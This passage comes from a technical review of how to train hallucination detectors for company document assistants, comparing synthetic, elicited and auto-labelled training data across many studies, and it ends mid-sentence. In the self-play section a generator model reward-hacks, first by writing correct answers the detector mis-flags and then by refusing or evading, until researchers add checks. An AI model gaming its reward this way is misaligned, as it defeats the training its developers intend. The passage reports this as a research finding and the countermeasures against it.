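Unweighted synthetic data was slightly worse than a few hundred real examples, but weighting it closed more than half of the gap to the full real set. Weighting helped even when a classifier trained on the small real set alone performed poorly. On a test of irony in tweets, that classifier reached only 62.5% accuracy, but weighting still raised the accuracy of the synthetic data from 76.9% to 81.9%.

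A company could try the same with labelled claims from its own assistant, but if the assistant rarely errs, finding even 100 hallucinated claims would take a lot of checking.

Kuo and colleagues also assume that the generated texts are already distributed like real ones, so that only the relation between text and label needs correcting. This assumption may not hold for hallucination detection, where the text is a document together with a claim, and it is uncertain whether synthetic claims look like real ones. Weighting can increase the influence of the few training claims that leave out the €500 limit, but it cannot supply such claims if the generator never wrote any.

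## Moving the training data closer to real errors

A team whose synthetic claims don't contain the right kinds of errors has to get examples another way. It can provoke a model into making mistakes, label the answers its assistant already gives in normal use, or train the generator against the detector.

### Provoking a model's own errors

An assistant that has the handbook passage will seldom get the filing deadline wrong. Without the passage it has to guess. If it guesses 60 days, the team can pair that answer with the handbook and has a hallucinated claim that nobody wrote on purpose. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, built the PsiloQA collection this way:

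1. GPT-4o reads a Wikipedia passage and writes three questions of varying difficulty, with answers.
2. Other language models, 24 in all, answer the questions without the passage.
3. GPT-4o compares each answer with the passage and the reference answer, and marks the wrong words.
4. Filters remove faulty markings, refusals, subjective questions and questions that make no sense without the passage.

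This produced about 64,000 training answers in 14 languages, including about 23,000 in English. The labelling cost $535, less than one cent per answer. Rykov and colleagues estimate that the human labels for RAGTruth's answers to questions cost about $3,000, or roughly 50 cents per answer.

GPT-4o's labels seem fairly good. Three people marked the errors in 100 English answers, and the researchers measured the overlap between two sets of markings as the number of characters marked in both divided by the number marked in either. The overlap averaged 77% between two people and was 71% between GPT-4o and the three people's combined markings.

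To see whether elicited errors prepare a detector for other collections, the researchers fine-tuned one small model on English PsiloQA, on RAGTruth's answers to questions, and on both. The table gives average precision, which is high when the detector scores wrong characters above correct ones:

| Test collection | Trained on RAGTruth | Trained on PsiloQA | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM (English) | 46% | 70% | 67% |
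| HalluEntity | 41% | 56% | 63% |
| FAVA-Bench | 19% | 23% | 17% |

PsiloQA beat the human-labelled data on all three, although the two were level on FAVA-Bench by the overlap measure. But PsiloQA had several advantages. Its English portion is more than four times the size of the RAGTruth portion, and its answers come from the same models as those in Mu-SHROOM. HalluEntity consists of ChatGPT's biographies of well-known people, so its errors, like PsiloQA's, are facts recalled wrongly. The researchers did not test on RAGTruth, where the models worked from supplied documents, as a company assistant does.

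Withholding the document mostly produces one kind of error, a wrong fact in reply to a factual question. The marked errors are therefore short, and about 50,000 have fewer than five words. Many probably contradict the passage, as "60 days" does, whereas most errors in RAGTruth's answers to questions add unsupported information. A model that has no document cannot misread an empty form field or combine two policies. Rykov and colleagues acknowledge that their method may under-represent some types of error. The difference between the datasets shows up when a detector trained on RAGTruth is tested on PsiloQA. LettuceDetect, one such detector, reached an average precision of 54% on English PsiloQA, while the same base model trained on PsiloQA reached 82%.

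A milder version withholds only the passage that contains the answer and leaves similar passages in place, which is close to what happens when a company's search returns the wrong page. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) applied this method to Wikipedia facts too recent for the models to have learned in training. Four models answered 4,623 prompts, half with the crucial passage and half without, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the errors. The resulting detector, which reads a small language model's internal activity as that model processes an answer, scored an AUROC of 0.87 on RAGTruth's answers to questions without having trained on RAGTruth. LettuceDetect, which had trained on it, scored 0.92. On HDM-Bench, a collection of natural errors that neither had trained on, the new detector scored 0.73 and LettuceDetect 0.61. The HDM-Bench result is encouraging for training on elicited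 errors, but the two detectors also differ in design, so the training data may not explain the whole gap.

The method produces fewer hallucinations as models improve. Llama 2 7B hallucinated on 71% of the prompts that lacked the crucial passage. Qwen3-4B, a newer and smaller model, hallucinated on only 2.9%, less often than when it had the passage (8.3%). Collecting 1,000 hallucinations would take about 1,400 such prompts with Llama 2 and about 35,000 with Qwen3. A team can keep using the older model, but then it trains its detector on that model's mistakes instead of a newer model's.

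### Labelling real answers automatically

The most realistic errors come from collecting the assistant's ordinary answers and having a large model label them. But the labels can then be unreliable, especially when errors are rare. As an invented example, suppose 15 of 1,000 claims are hallucinated, and the labelling model catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It will produce 12 correct "hallucinated" labels and about 98 false ones. Provoking some extra errors reduces this problem. The detector in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) is trained on two answers to each question, one written with the evidence and one without, both labelled by an LLM judge.

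The best evidence for using real model output comes from summarisation. In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) had five models of different sizes summarise news articles, then used a 540-billion-parameter model to label the 1.4 million summaries. Weak summarisers produced most of the errors. The labelling model rejected 68% of the smallest model's summaries and 14% of the largest model's. When researchers checked 100 labels by hand, 89 were right.

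They also separated the benefit of realistic text from the benefit of accurate labels. For comparison they used Falsesum, an earlier method that alters phrases in human-written summaries and assumes that the result is false. Every version of the detector trained on 100,000 examples, plus a collection of human-made sentence pairs called ANLI:

| Summaries | Labels | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, then altered | Falsesum's own | 0.808 |
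| Human-written, then altered | From the large model | 0.853 |
| Written by models | From the large model, with some flipped to match Falsesum's accuracy | 0.855 |
| Written by models | From the large model | 0.864 |

Relabelling the altered summaries helped almost exactly as much as replacing them with real ones, and doing both added only about one point more. A team that already has synthetic claims might therefore improve its detector considerably just by relabelling them. A further filter, however, made the labels more accurate without improving the detector, whereas the label filter in FaithLens did improve it.

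The closest test to a company assistant comes from Chen and colleagues. On TRIVIA+, their collection of natural errors, the labelling model was right about 74.9% of the answers. They fine-tuned the same detector on its labels, on human labels, and on human labels that they had made worse in three ways:

| Training labels | Share wrong | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, final | – | 0.663 | 72.7% |
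| From the labelling model | 25% | 0.643 | 70.1% |
| Human, with the dissenting votes of certain annotators | 15% | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Human, with dissenting votes picked at random | 15% | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Human, with labels flipped at random | 15% | 0.631 | 73.2% |

F1 fell by only 0.02, from 0.663 with human labels to 0.643 with automatic labels, even though a quarter of the automatic labels were wrong. One reason is that human labels had raised F1 by only 0.14 over a detector that flagged every answer, which would score about 0.52 because 35% of the answers are hallucinated. Switching to automatic labels lost a seventh of that gain. The choice of threshold probably helped too. Chen and colleagues picked the threshold that gave each fine-tuned detector its highest F1, which can offset a labeller's tendency to flag too many answers. Their LLM judge, which had the same 74.9% accuracy, did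 flag too many, since 40% of the answers it flagged were not hallucinated. Some of the 0.02 difference may also be chance.

The detector trained on automatic labels still scored below that judge's 0.694. The detector in Gekhman and colleagues' study outperformed its labeller (AUROC 0.878 against 0.849), but it had 1.4 million training examples and much better labels. A company that trains on a few thousand automatic labels can expect a detector that is cheaper than the judge but probably less accurate.

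If labelling mistakes are scattered at random, correct labels on similar claims outnumber them. But a labelling model makes its mistakes on hard cases, and it tends to make the same one each time. Suppose it accepts "Your department head must approve the report" in 80 of 100 answers that leave out the €500 limit. The detector then learns that leaving out the limit is fine, and collecting ten times as many answers doesn't correct the error.

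Text classification provides some evidence of this. According to *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022), the older language model BERT lost only about 10% of its accuracy when 70% of the labels were randomly wrong, but up to 35% when an automatic method produced the labels and half were wrong. The two results come from different data sets and languages, so the comparison is rough. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) adds that errors in labels from language models depend on how the categories are related, unlike random errors.

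For hallucination detectors, the evidence is inconsistent. Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that noise concentrated on particular examples hurts significantly more than random noise, but they found no significant difference in their experiments, as the F1 scores in the table suggest. An average over all answers could easily hide the problem. If only one error in twenty is an omitted condition, missing all of them lowers a detector's recall by only five points.

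Automatic labels do much more harm in the test set than in the training set. When Chen and colleagues tested a judge prompted with a few worked examples, its F1 was 0.692 against human labels and 0.929 against the labelling model's. The judge presumably made many of the same mistakes as the labelling model, and those counted as correct in the second score. A team that trains entirely on automatic labels still needs people to label its test set.

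### Training the generator against the detector

A fixed generator's errors stop being useful for training once the detector has learned to recognise them. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore alternates between training two copies of one small model, a detector and a generator. The detector is first trained on RAGTruth's human labels. The generator receives a question and some passages and has to write a plausible answer that the passages do not support.

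The detector judges each answer ten times, with some randomness so that its verdicts can differ. If *p* is the share of tries in which it catches the error, the generator's reward is

reward = 0 if *p* = 0, and 1 − *p* otherwise.

The generator gets no reward for an obvious error, such as "you have a full year to file", that the detector catches ten times out of ten. It gets a reward of 0.7 for an error the detector catches three times out of ten. It also gets no reward for an error the detector never catches, because the aim is to produce errors that are hard but possible to detect. After each round of training, the researchers freeze the generator and have it write new errors. They keep those with a positive reward, add faithful answers from the original model, and train the detector on the mixture.

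The generator soon found ways to earn the reward without writing errors. The simplest was to answer correctly. If it writes "you have 30 days" and the detector wrongly flags this once in ten tries, the reward is 0.9, and a correct answer enters the training data with the label "hallucinated". Yang and colleagues therefore pay the reward only if the answer passes at least one of two checks:

- The reference answer to the question, or another name for it, does not appear.
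- The answer names a person, place, date or similar item that appears in neither the question nor the passages.

The generator then learned to refuse, or to write something trivial or evasive, which passes the check for a missing reference answer. Asked in what year a certain chemist died, an evasive answer might say only that he was active in the mid-19th century. The researchers added a penalty for such replies, using keywords to find refusals and the original model to find evasions. The complete rule is

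reward = −1 if the answer is trivial, evasive or a refusal, and *g* × (the reward above) otherwise,

where *g* is 1 if the answer passes either check and 0 if it passes neither.

These safeguards also restrict the kinds of error the generator can learn. Suppose the question is who approves expense reports. The answer "Your department head must approve the report" wrongly omits the €500 limit, but it gets no reward because it contains the reference answer and names nothing new. Training therefore doesn't reward the generator for writing the subtle omissions that most other methods also miss.

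Yang and colleagues tested the safeguards by removing them and having the generator write 500 answers each time:

| Version | Real hallucinations in a sample of 10 | Average reward | Answers with a positive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 9 | 0.288 | 91 |
| No penalty for trivial answers | 7 | 0.333 | 277 |
| No checks | 0 | 1.000 | 500 |

Without the checks, the generator stopped producing hallucinations. (The average of 1.000 doesn't fit the published formula, which cannot give more than 0.9 with ten tries.) The other figures in the first column are much less certain, because they come from ten examples each. Nine out of ten is compatible with a true share from about 55% to nearly 100%, so the labels could be as good as Gekhman and colleagues' or considerably worse. With the safeguards, only 91 of 500 answers were usable, so a team would have to generate about 27,500 answers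 to get 5,000 errors.

To find out whether the changing generator was responsible for the gains, the researchers ran a control in which the generator stayed fixed while the detector got the same amount of training. The scores are F1 averaged over the two labels, in percent, on a cleaned version of the human-labelled claims that Tang and colleagues used to test MiniCheck:

| | Before self-play | After round 1 | After round 2 |
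|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed generator | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |
| Evolving generator | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |

In the first round, the fixed generator did nearly as well as the evolving one. In the second, it made the detector far worse than at the start, while the evolving generator improved it slightly again. This is good evidence that repeated training on one generator's errors can do harm, but a team that plans a single round has little reason to build the more complicated system. After two rounds, the detector was still behind FaithLens, at 86.4.

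The average also doesn't show that the score on the RAGTruth portion of these claims, where a company would least want a decline, fell from 93.5 to 88.1 over the two rounds with the evolving generator. Results were better in a different experiment on RAGTruth's original test set, where one round of self-play raised the F1 of a Qwen2.5-based detector from 78.9 to 80.5 and that of a Llama 3.1-based detector from 77.3 to 78.4. On question answering alone, the gains were 2.1 and 0.6 points, respectively.

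The reward doesn't compare the generated errors with those of a working assistant. The generator learns to write errors that are hard for this particular detector to catch, and these may be errors no assistant would make. Pandit and colleagues' medical data suggest that making errors harder to detect can even move the training data further from real ones.

### Adding a small set of human labels

All of these methods can include some human-labelled examples, and even a few improve results in related tasks. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, studied four datasets for checking claims against a text and four for answering questions from a text. They kept the size of each training set constant and gradually replaced the human-written examples with ones generated by GPT-3.5. Replacing up to 90% usually did little harm, but replacing the last 10% sharply reduced performance.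 In training sets of 5,000 examples, including 125 human-written ones gave reliably better results than including none.

They also estimated how many synthetic examples it would take to match 200 human ones. They fitted a curve to the scores of models trained only on synthetic data,

score = *a* + *b* × log(number of synthetic examples),

and read off the number at which it reached the score of a model that had the extra 200. The answer varied enormously. On WANLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the median was about 16,900, which makes one human example worth about 85 synthetic ones. On FEVER, which has claims about Wikipedia, it was 237, or roughly one for one, because the scores there had stopped improving. At the prices Zhang and colleagues reported, about 20 cents for a human label and under one cent for a synthetic example, human labels would be the better buy on WANLI but probably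 not on FEVER.

The human examples came from the same collections as the test questions, so the model may have learned patterns specific to those collections. To check, Ashok and May trained on some claim-checking collections and tested on another, and a larger share of synthetic data still lowered accuracy. But people wrote these claims deliberately, whereas a company's human-labelled examples would be errors a model made by accident, which may be more or less useful for training than the deliberate claims.

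Adding synthetic data to human data can also make a detector worse. In Gekhman and colleagues' comparison, a detector trained only on ANLI's human-made pairs had an average AUROC of 0.820. Adding 100,000 examples from Falsesum lowered it to 0.808, and adding those from another method that alters human-written summaries lowered it to 0.784. Adding the automatically labelled model summaries raised it to 0.864. In Rykov and colleagues' experiment, training on PsiloQA and RAGTruth together gave higher average precision than training on PsiloQA alone on only one of the three test collections. A team should therefore compare a detector trained on the mixture with one trained on its human-labelled data alone.

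None of these experiments combined a few hundred labelled claims from a working company assistant with a large synthetic set. A company would also have to label more than 125 of its own examples to get a set comparable to the 125 that helped Ashok and May, because a random sample of that size from an accurate assistant contains very few hallucinations.

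## How well detectors trained on synthetic claims do on real errors

A detector can recognise nearly every error of the kind it was trained on and still miss the errors a company's assistant makes. Several studies have tested for this by training a detector on synthetic claims and running it on real errors. Many of them report only the resulting score, which is hard to judge without other scores for comparison.

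### The four scores in a fair test

Suppose a detector trained on claims generated from the expenses handbook has a balanced accuracy of 75% on the assistant's real errors. To know what that is worth, the team needs three more scores. The figures are invented:

| Score | Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Synthetic errors | New errors made by the same method | 95% |
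| B | Synthetic errors | Real errors | 75% |
| C | Neither | Real errors | 70% |
| D | Real errors | Real errors | 85% |

The synthetic test overstates the detector's performance by A − B, or 20 points. The synthetic training contributed B − C, or 5 points, and the lack of real training errors costs the team D − B, or 10 points. The share of the possible improvement that the synthetic data delivered is

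(B − C) / (D − C) = 5 / 15,

or one third. All four scores should come from the same underlying model, because a larger model may do better for reasons unrelated to its training data. None of the studies below reports all four.

### How far scores fall on real errors

Goyal and Durrett measured the fall from A to B for news summaries in 2021. They made synthetic errors with the word-swapping program and the paraphrasing model, and trained three small detectors on each kind. One detector judged a summary as a whole, and the other two judged each grammatical link between two words. The ranges below cover all three:

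| Balanced accuracy | Word swapping | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail, new synthetic errors | 95–96% | 91–98% |
| CNN and Daily Mail, real errors | 72–77% | 64–72% |
| BBC, new synthetic errors | 94–96% | 96–98% |
| BBC, real errors | 51–54% | 52–54% |

On the BBC summaries, the detectors were hardly better than chance at finding real errors, although they scored as high as before on synthetic ones. The difference between the two collections is consistent with the types of error in each. Word swapping can imitate the garbled facts common in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, but not the invented content common in the BBC ones.

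Even the 72–77% depended on some real labels, because Goyal and Durrett used human-labelled summaries to choose when to stop training. During training, the detector's score on synthetic errors rose steadily while its score on real errors went up and down, so a team with only synthetic errors would have had no way to tell when to stop.

In the test closest to everyday company use, Poey, Liu and Zhong (*RAGulator*, 2025) built detectors for the internal assistants at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. They made about 74,000 training examples from public collections without asking a model to write any errors. More than two thirds of the hallucinated examples pair a sentence from a summary with an unrelated article. The rest come from pairs of sentences that people had labelled as contradictory or different in meaning, with random sentences added to one sentence in each pair to imitate a document.

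The detectors were then tested on 570 hand-labelled answers from the bank's systems, 386 about sustainability documents and 184 about credit policy. The detector chosen for live use had an AUROC of 0.870 on the sustainability answers and 0.901 on the credit policy answers, compared with 0.937 to 0.995 on new examples from the public collections.

That is a small drop for a detector trained on such crude errors, and the bank's answers may explain it. About 43% of them were hallucinated, compared with an estimated 22% for the Korean finance chatbot, so the collection may contain many obvious errors. A second detector, which used only simple measures of how similar an answer's wording and meaning were to the documents, did about as well (0.897 and 0.896), so most of the errors must have differed noticeably from the source text. Such measures would probably miss the error in "Your department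 head must approve the report", which omits the €500 limit but shares nearly all its words with the handbook.

Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, found a different pattern in reviews of scientific papers. They had a language model, Qwen3-32B, insert false statements into human-written reviews from two AI conferences. They trained detectors on altered reviews from one conference and tested them on those from the other. For a test on real errors, two experts compared 1,161 unaltered reviews from the second conference with the papers and found 20 that contained a false statement.

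| Detector | Inserted errors: caught | Inserted errors: false alarms | Real errors: caught | Real errors: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | About 11% | 16 of 20 | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | About 13% | 20 of 20 | 22.1% |

(The false-alarm rates for inserted errors are calculated from the published accuracy, assuming that half of the test reviews were altered.)

The catch rates are uncertain because they are based on only 20 real errors. A detector that catches all 20 could have a true rate as low as 83%. The false-alarm rates are much more certain because they are based on 1,141 reviews without errors. They were roughly twice as high as in the synthetic test.

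One possible cause is the choice of clean examples. To avoid reviews that were already wrong, Lin and colleagues built their data only from reviews that agreed with the conference's summary of the reviewers' opinions. A detector trained on these would seldom have seen an accurate review with an unusual opinion. Lin and colleagues also found false alarms caused by reviewers who repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper under review. A company that takes its grounded examples only from its assistant's best answers could have a similar problem.

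The real errors in this test are people's mistakes, not a language model's, but some resemble the errors an assistant makes. In a separate check, the experts confirmed that one reviewer had referred to the model as Phi-3 when the paper used Phi-2, and that another had asked about a threshold of 0.5 when the paper's was 0.2.

### What the synthetic training adds

Training on synthetic claims can improve a detector's performance on real errors even if it still scores many points lower on them than on synthetic ones. To measure the improvement, most researchers use LLM-AggreFact, the set of human-labelled claims mentioned in earlier sections. *MiniCheck* introduced it as a combination of ten existing collections, with about 13,000 claims in its test portion, and it now also includes RAGTruth. Nearly all the claims are sentences that language models wrote while summarising texts or answering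 questions. In one collection, WiCE, people wrote the claims for Wikipedia. The main score is the average balanced accuracy across the collections, so a small collection counts as much as a large one.

The best version of MiniCheck had two kinds of training data: about 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 human-made sentence pairs from ANLI. Without the synthetic examples, its score was much lower:

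| Training data | Same threshold everywhere | Threshold tuned for each collection |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI only | 59.9% | 69.1% |
| ANLI and synthetic examples | 74.7% | 75.1% |

The gain is 14.8 points in the first column but only 6.0 in the second. Trained on ANLI alone, the detector ranked claims fairly well, but the fixed threshold did not cleanly separate supported claims from unsupported ones. More than half of the synthetic data's benefit came from correcting this. A company without labelled claims needs that correction, but a company that has some can get much of it by moving the threshold. Leaving out one of the two generation methods lowered the score by only 2.0 or 3.2 points, so either method was nearly enough alone.

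The gain was smaller for AlignScore, an older detector that was a better starting model and had already been trained on 4.7 million examples of related tasks. Further training on the same 14,000 synthetic examples raised it from 70.4% to 72.7% with a fixed threshold, and from 72.2% to 73.7% with tuned thresholds.

Bergeron and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, a general model that could already do the task when prompted. Their synthetic training raised its average from 73.8% to 75.7%, but the effect varied with the kind of text. The averages for each kind are calculated from the published scores:

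| Kind of text | Collections | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news and conversations | 4 | 71.8% | 70.7% |
| Answers written mainly from retrieved documents | 4 | 71.9% | 75.7% |
| Answers checked against documents found afterwards | 2 | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| Wikipedia sentences written by people (WiCE) | 1 | 68.9% | 80.1% |
| All | 11 | 73.8% | 75.7% |

The detector got worse on five of the 11 collections. Its largest gain, 11.2 points, was on WiCE, which contains no model errors. The next largest, 8.8 points, was on sentences from AI search engines. The average gain across the other nine collections was about 0.1 points.

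The second row of the table is the most relevant to a company, and it is more encouraging than the overall average. Scores improved on all four collections in that row, but the gain on RAGTruth was only 0.3 points, from 83.7% to 84.0%, which could easily be chance.

Some of the overall gain may come from learning the answer format rather than from detecting hallucinations better. Bergeron and colleagues required answers in a fixed format and counted any other answer as wrong. Their smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 35%, well below chance, presumably because it often broke the format. The untrained Qwen3-4B may sometimes have done so too. Step-by-step reasoning also mattered far more than the training. When the researchers switched it off in the trained detector, the detector's average fell by 8.1 points, to 67.6%.

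The gains were larger in the peer-review test. For the 1,161 real reviews, the balanced accuracies below are calculated from the published counts:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 89.0% |

Training helped Qwen3-32B catch only one more real error, 20 instead of 19. The firmer improvement was in false alarms, which fell from 337 to 252. Its accuracy rose 23 points on the test with inserted errors, from 63% to 86%, but only about 6 points on the test with real errors, so a team that relied on the synthetic test would have overestimated the benefit of training.

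The untrained Qwen3-32B caught 61% of the inserted errors and 95% of the real ones. The inserted errors may have been subtler, or the experts may have noticed only the more obvious real ones. Either way, synthetic errors are not always easier to detect than real ones.

Training on text from the same field may explain why the gains were larger here than on LLM-AggreFact. Four ready-made detectors, built for general text, had accuracies of only 51–52% on the altered reviews. The detector trained on errors inserted by Qwen3-32B did about as well on errors inserted by Llama 3.3 or Mistral, with its F1 changing by at most 0.02. For this task, changing the subject seems to have hurt detection much more than changing the model that inserted the errors. This supports generating claims from a company's own documents, though none of these studies tested this on a company's assistant.

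A detector trained on synthetic data can also do worse than one that needs no training. Zhang and colleagues compared their trained detectors with four training-free methods on the simulated chatbot's replies. The best of the four had an F1 of 0.687, scoring below the detectors trained on rewritten answers and on HaluEval but above the one trained on FADE.

### What real training errors would add

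Only Goyal and Durrett trained the same models on real errors as well. They used 2,000 BBC summaries in which people had marked the wrong words, and tested on 500 others:

| Detector | Synthetic training, better method | Human-labelled training |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the whole summary | 54.2% | 65.6% |
| Judges each link, trained with labels for whole summaries | 53.6% | 70.9% |
| Judges each link, trained with labels for words or links | 53.0% | 78.7% |

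The synthetic sets had 40,000 to 50,000 examples, at least 20 times as many as the human-labelled one. If an untrained detector scores 50%, the best synthetic training achieved only (53.0 − 50) / (78.7 − 50), or about 10%, of the possible improvement in the last row. The table also supports having people mark which words are wrong when they label real errors. This takes more effort than judging the text as a whole, but it raised the score of the detector that judged each link by almost 8 points.

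The same human-labelled data was nearly useless for the other news collection, which consists of CNN and Daily Mail summaries. The best detector trained on the BBC errors scored 55.9% on these summaries, while the best one trained on synthetic errors made from CNN and Daily Mail text scored 76.7%. Real errors from a different setting were therefore much worse training data than synthetic errors from the same setting. Rykov and colleagues' comparison of RAGTruth with elicited errors supports the same conclusion.

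A change of summarisation model did far less damage. For each of four models, Goyal and Durrett trained a detector once with some of that model's own labelled summaries and once with only other systems' summaries:

| Summarisation model tested | Own errors included | Only others' errors |
|---|---|---|
| BERTS2S | 79.6% | 82.3% |
| PTGEN | 75.8% | 77.0% |
| TConvS2S | 76.7% | 74.1% |
| TRANS2S | 84.5% | 85.3% |

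Leaving out the model's own errors made little difference, and in three of the four cases the score was slightly higher without them. This is mildly reassuring for a company that labels its assistant's errors and later switches to another language model. But all four summarisation models were trained on the same BBC articles, so they probably made similar errors. Two current language models can differ much more, as GPT-4o and Gemini did on the Korean finance questions.

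None of the studies compared here has repeated this experiment with a current assistant, so it is unknown how much worse a company's detector would do today if trained on synthetic claims instead of the same number of real ones.

### Compared with LLM judges

A company that can send its documents to a large general model may not need to train anything. The table compares detectors trained on synthetic data with LLM judges on the same real errors:

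| Test | Measure | Trained detector | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact, original ten collections | Balanced accuracy | 74.7% (MiniCheck) | 75.3% (GPT-4) |
| LLM-AggreFact, 11 collections | Balanced accuracy | 75.7% (Bergeron and colleagues) | 77.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| RAGTruth alone | Balanced accuracy | 84.0% (the same) | 86.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Peer reviews | Balanced accuracy | 89.0% (Qwen3-32B) | 92.4% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
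| Bank, sustainability | AUROC | 0.870 | 0.817 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Bank, credit policy | AUROC | 0.901 | 0.757 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Simulated chatbot | F1 | 0.762 | 0.608 (G-Eval) |

The commercial judges score 0.6 to 3.4 points higher than the trained detectors in the first four rows, but the trained detectors do clearly better in the last three. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers used the judges. At the bank, the judge in the table was Llama 3.1 with a single prompt. Poey and colleagues also ran the same model through RAGAS, a program that splits an answer into claims and checks each one. With RAGAS, its F1 was 81.8 and 82.7 on the two sets of answers, compared with 77.6 and 80.3 for the trained detector. Its AUROC was still lower than the detector's.

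Judges also did no better than a small trained model at finding the exact words at fault. Kobus, Lancelot and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, describe a competition entry from the aircraft maker Airbus for marking false words in answers to factual questions. The researchers searched Wikipedia for evidence, since the competition supplied none. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write about 48,000 training examples by answering questions and then adding an error, and they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on them. They also prompted Gemini to mark the words itself. The scores measure how far the detector's markings overlap with the annotators', from 0 to 1:

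| Language | Fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B | Prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| German | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Spanish | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| French | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.54 |

A crude rule that marks every word missing from the evidence scored 0.36 in English, so the small model had learned more than word matching. The researchers did not test Llama before fine-tuning, so it is unknown how much the synthetic data helped. They caution that the methods still need a test with many correct answers. On the current test, a detector that often marks words in correct answers would score only slightly lower for it.

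Most of the judges in these comparisons are models from 2023 or 2024. The newest, Claude Opus 4.7, raised three false alarms on 1,141 accurate peer reviews, while the trained Qwen3-32B detector raised 252. Claude caught 17 of the 20 errors and the detector caught all 20, but that difference could be chance. Small detectors trained on synthetic data had nearly matched the best judges of 2024, but this result suggests that newer judges are better again, at least on long technical documents.

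The small detectors are still cheaper and faster to run. Checking the original LLM-AggreFact test portion cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with MiniCheck. The bank's busiest assistant handles up to 100 requests a minute. On the bank's hardware, RAGAS checked about five sentences a minute and the trained detector more than 1,100, on a single older graphics card. A ready-made version of MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters was about half as fast as the bank's own detector and matched it on both sets of answers (0.869 and 0.898). A firm may therefore be able to avoid both using the judge and training its own detector.

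### Faults in the test labels

Some of the human labels in these tests are wrong. According to the audit that Si and colleagues cite, the error rate is 6.6% across a group of benchmarks that includes LLM-AggreFact. Even a small error rate can matter a great deal when hallucinations are rare, because grounded claims mislabelled as hallucinated then make up a large part of all the claims with that label.

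As an invented example, take 1,000 claims, of which 80 are hallucinated. This is close to the share in LLM-AggreFact's RAGTruth portion (1,266 of 16,311). If annotators mislabel 5% of each kind, the result is:

| | Labelled hallucinated | Labelled grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Really hallucinated | 76 | 4 |
| Really grounded | 46 | 874 |

A perfect detector would flag only 76 of the 122 claims labelled hallucinated, so its measured recall would be 62%. It would pass 874 of the 878 claims labelled grounded, or 99.5%. Its measured balanced accuracy would therefore be about 81%.

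More generally, let *a* be the share of claims labelled hallucinated that are really grounded, and *b* the share of claims labelled grounded that are really hallucinated. If the detector treats mislabelled claims like any others of their true kind, then

measured balanced accuracy = 50% + (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true balanced accuracy − 50%).

Here *a* is 0.377 and *b* is 0.005, so the measured score is only 62% as far from 50% as the true score. Differences between detectors shrink in the same proportion, so a true gain of 3 points would appear as 1.9. The small gains on LLM-AggreFact may therefore understate the benefit of training. RAGTruth's labels are probably more accurate than those in this example, since the best judges score about 86% on it.

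ExpertQA, one of the other collections, is a more doubtful test. It contains answers to questions from specialists in 32 fields, and none of the 18 models that Bergeron and colleagues list scores above 61% on it. Either its labels are unreliable or the claims need knowledge that all of these models lack. In both cases, it does little to separate good detectors from bad ones, yet it counts for one eleventh of the average.

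The formula doesn't apply when the detector and the labels share the same mistakes, which raises the measured score instead. This probably happened when Chen and colleagues tested a judge against a model's labels. Scores on LLM-AggreFact, the bank's answers and the real peer reviews shouldn't be inflated in this way, because all three have human labels.

The two experts in the peer-review test may have missed some errors, and a detector's alarm on any of these would count as false. There is some evidence that they did not miss many. In the main test, where the experts read the reviews without seeing any detector's output, 20 of the 272 alarms were right (7.4%). In the separate check, experts examined 200 passages that a trained detector had flagged and confirmed 11 errors (5.5%). If the experts had missed many errors in the main test, the share in the separate check should have been noticeably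 higher than in the main test.

### The results side by side

The table shows which of the four scores each study provides. A dash means that the study reports no comparable figure.

| Study and real errors | Measure | A: new synthetic errors | C: real errors, before synthetic training | B: real errors, after synthetic training | D: real errors, after real training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and Durrett, CNN and Daily Mail summaries | Balanced accuracy | 91–98% | – | 64–77% | 56% (trained on BBC errors) |
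| Goyal and Durrett, BBC summaries | Balanced accuracy | 94–98% | – | 51–54% | 66–79% |
| *MiniCheck*, ten collections | Balanced accuracy | – | 59.9% (ANLI only) | 74.7% | – |
| *MiniCheck*, AlignScore on the same collections | Balanced accuracy | – | 70.4% | 72.7% | – |
| Bergeron and colleagues, 11 collections | Balanced accuracy | – | 73.8% | 75.7% | – |
| Lin and colleagues, peer reviews, Qwen3-32B | Balanced accuracy | 86% | 82.7% | 89.0% | – |
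| Poey and colleagues, bank answers | AUROC | 0.937–0.995 | – | 0.870 and 0.901 | – |
| Kobus and colleagues, factual answers in four languages | Overlap of marked text | – | – | 0.54 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, simulated chatbot | F1 | – | – | 0.63–0.76 | – |

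## Setting an alarm threshold and checking the detector in use

A detector with a balanced accuracy of 84% can still be wrong more often than right when it raises an alarm. HalluGuard, the detector that Bergeron and colleagues trained, has that score on the RAGTruth claims. Its counts there are:

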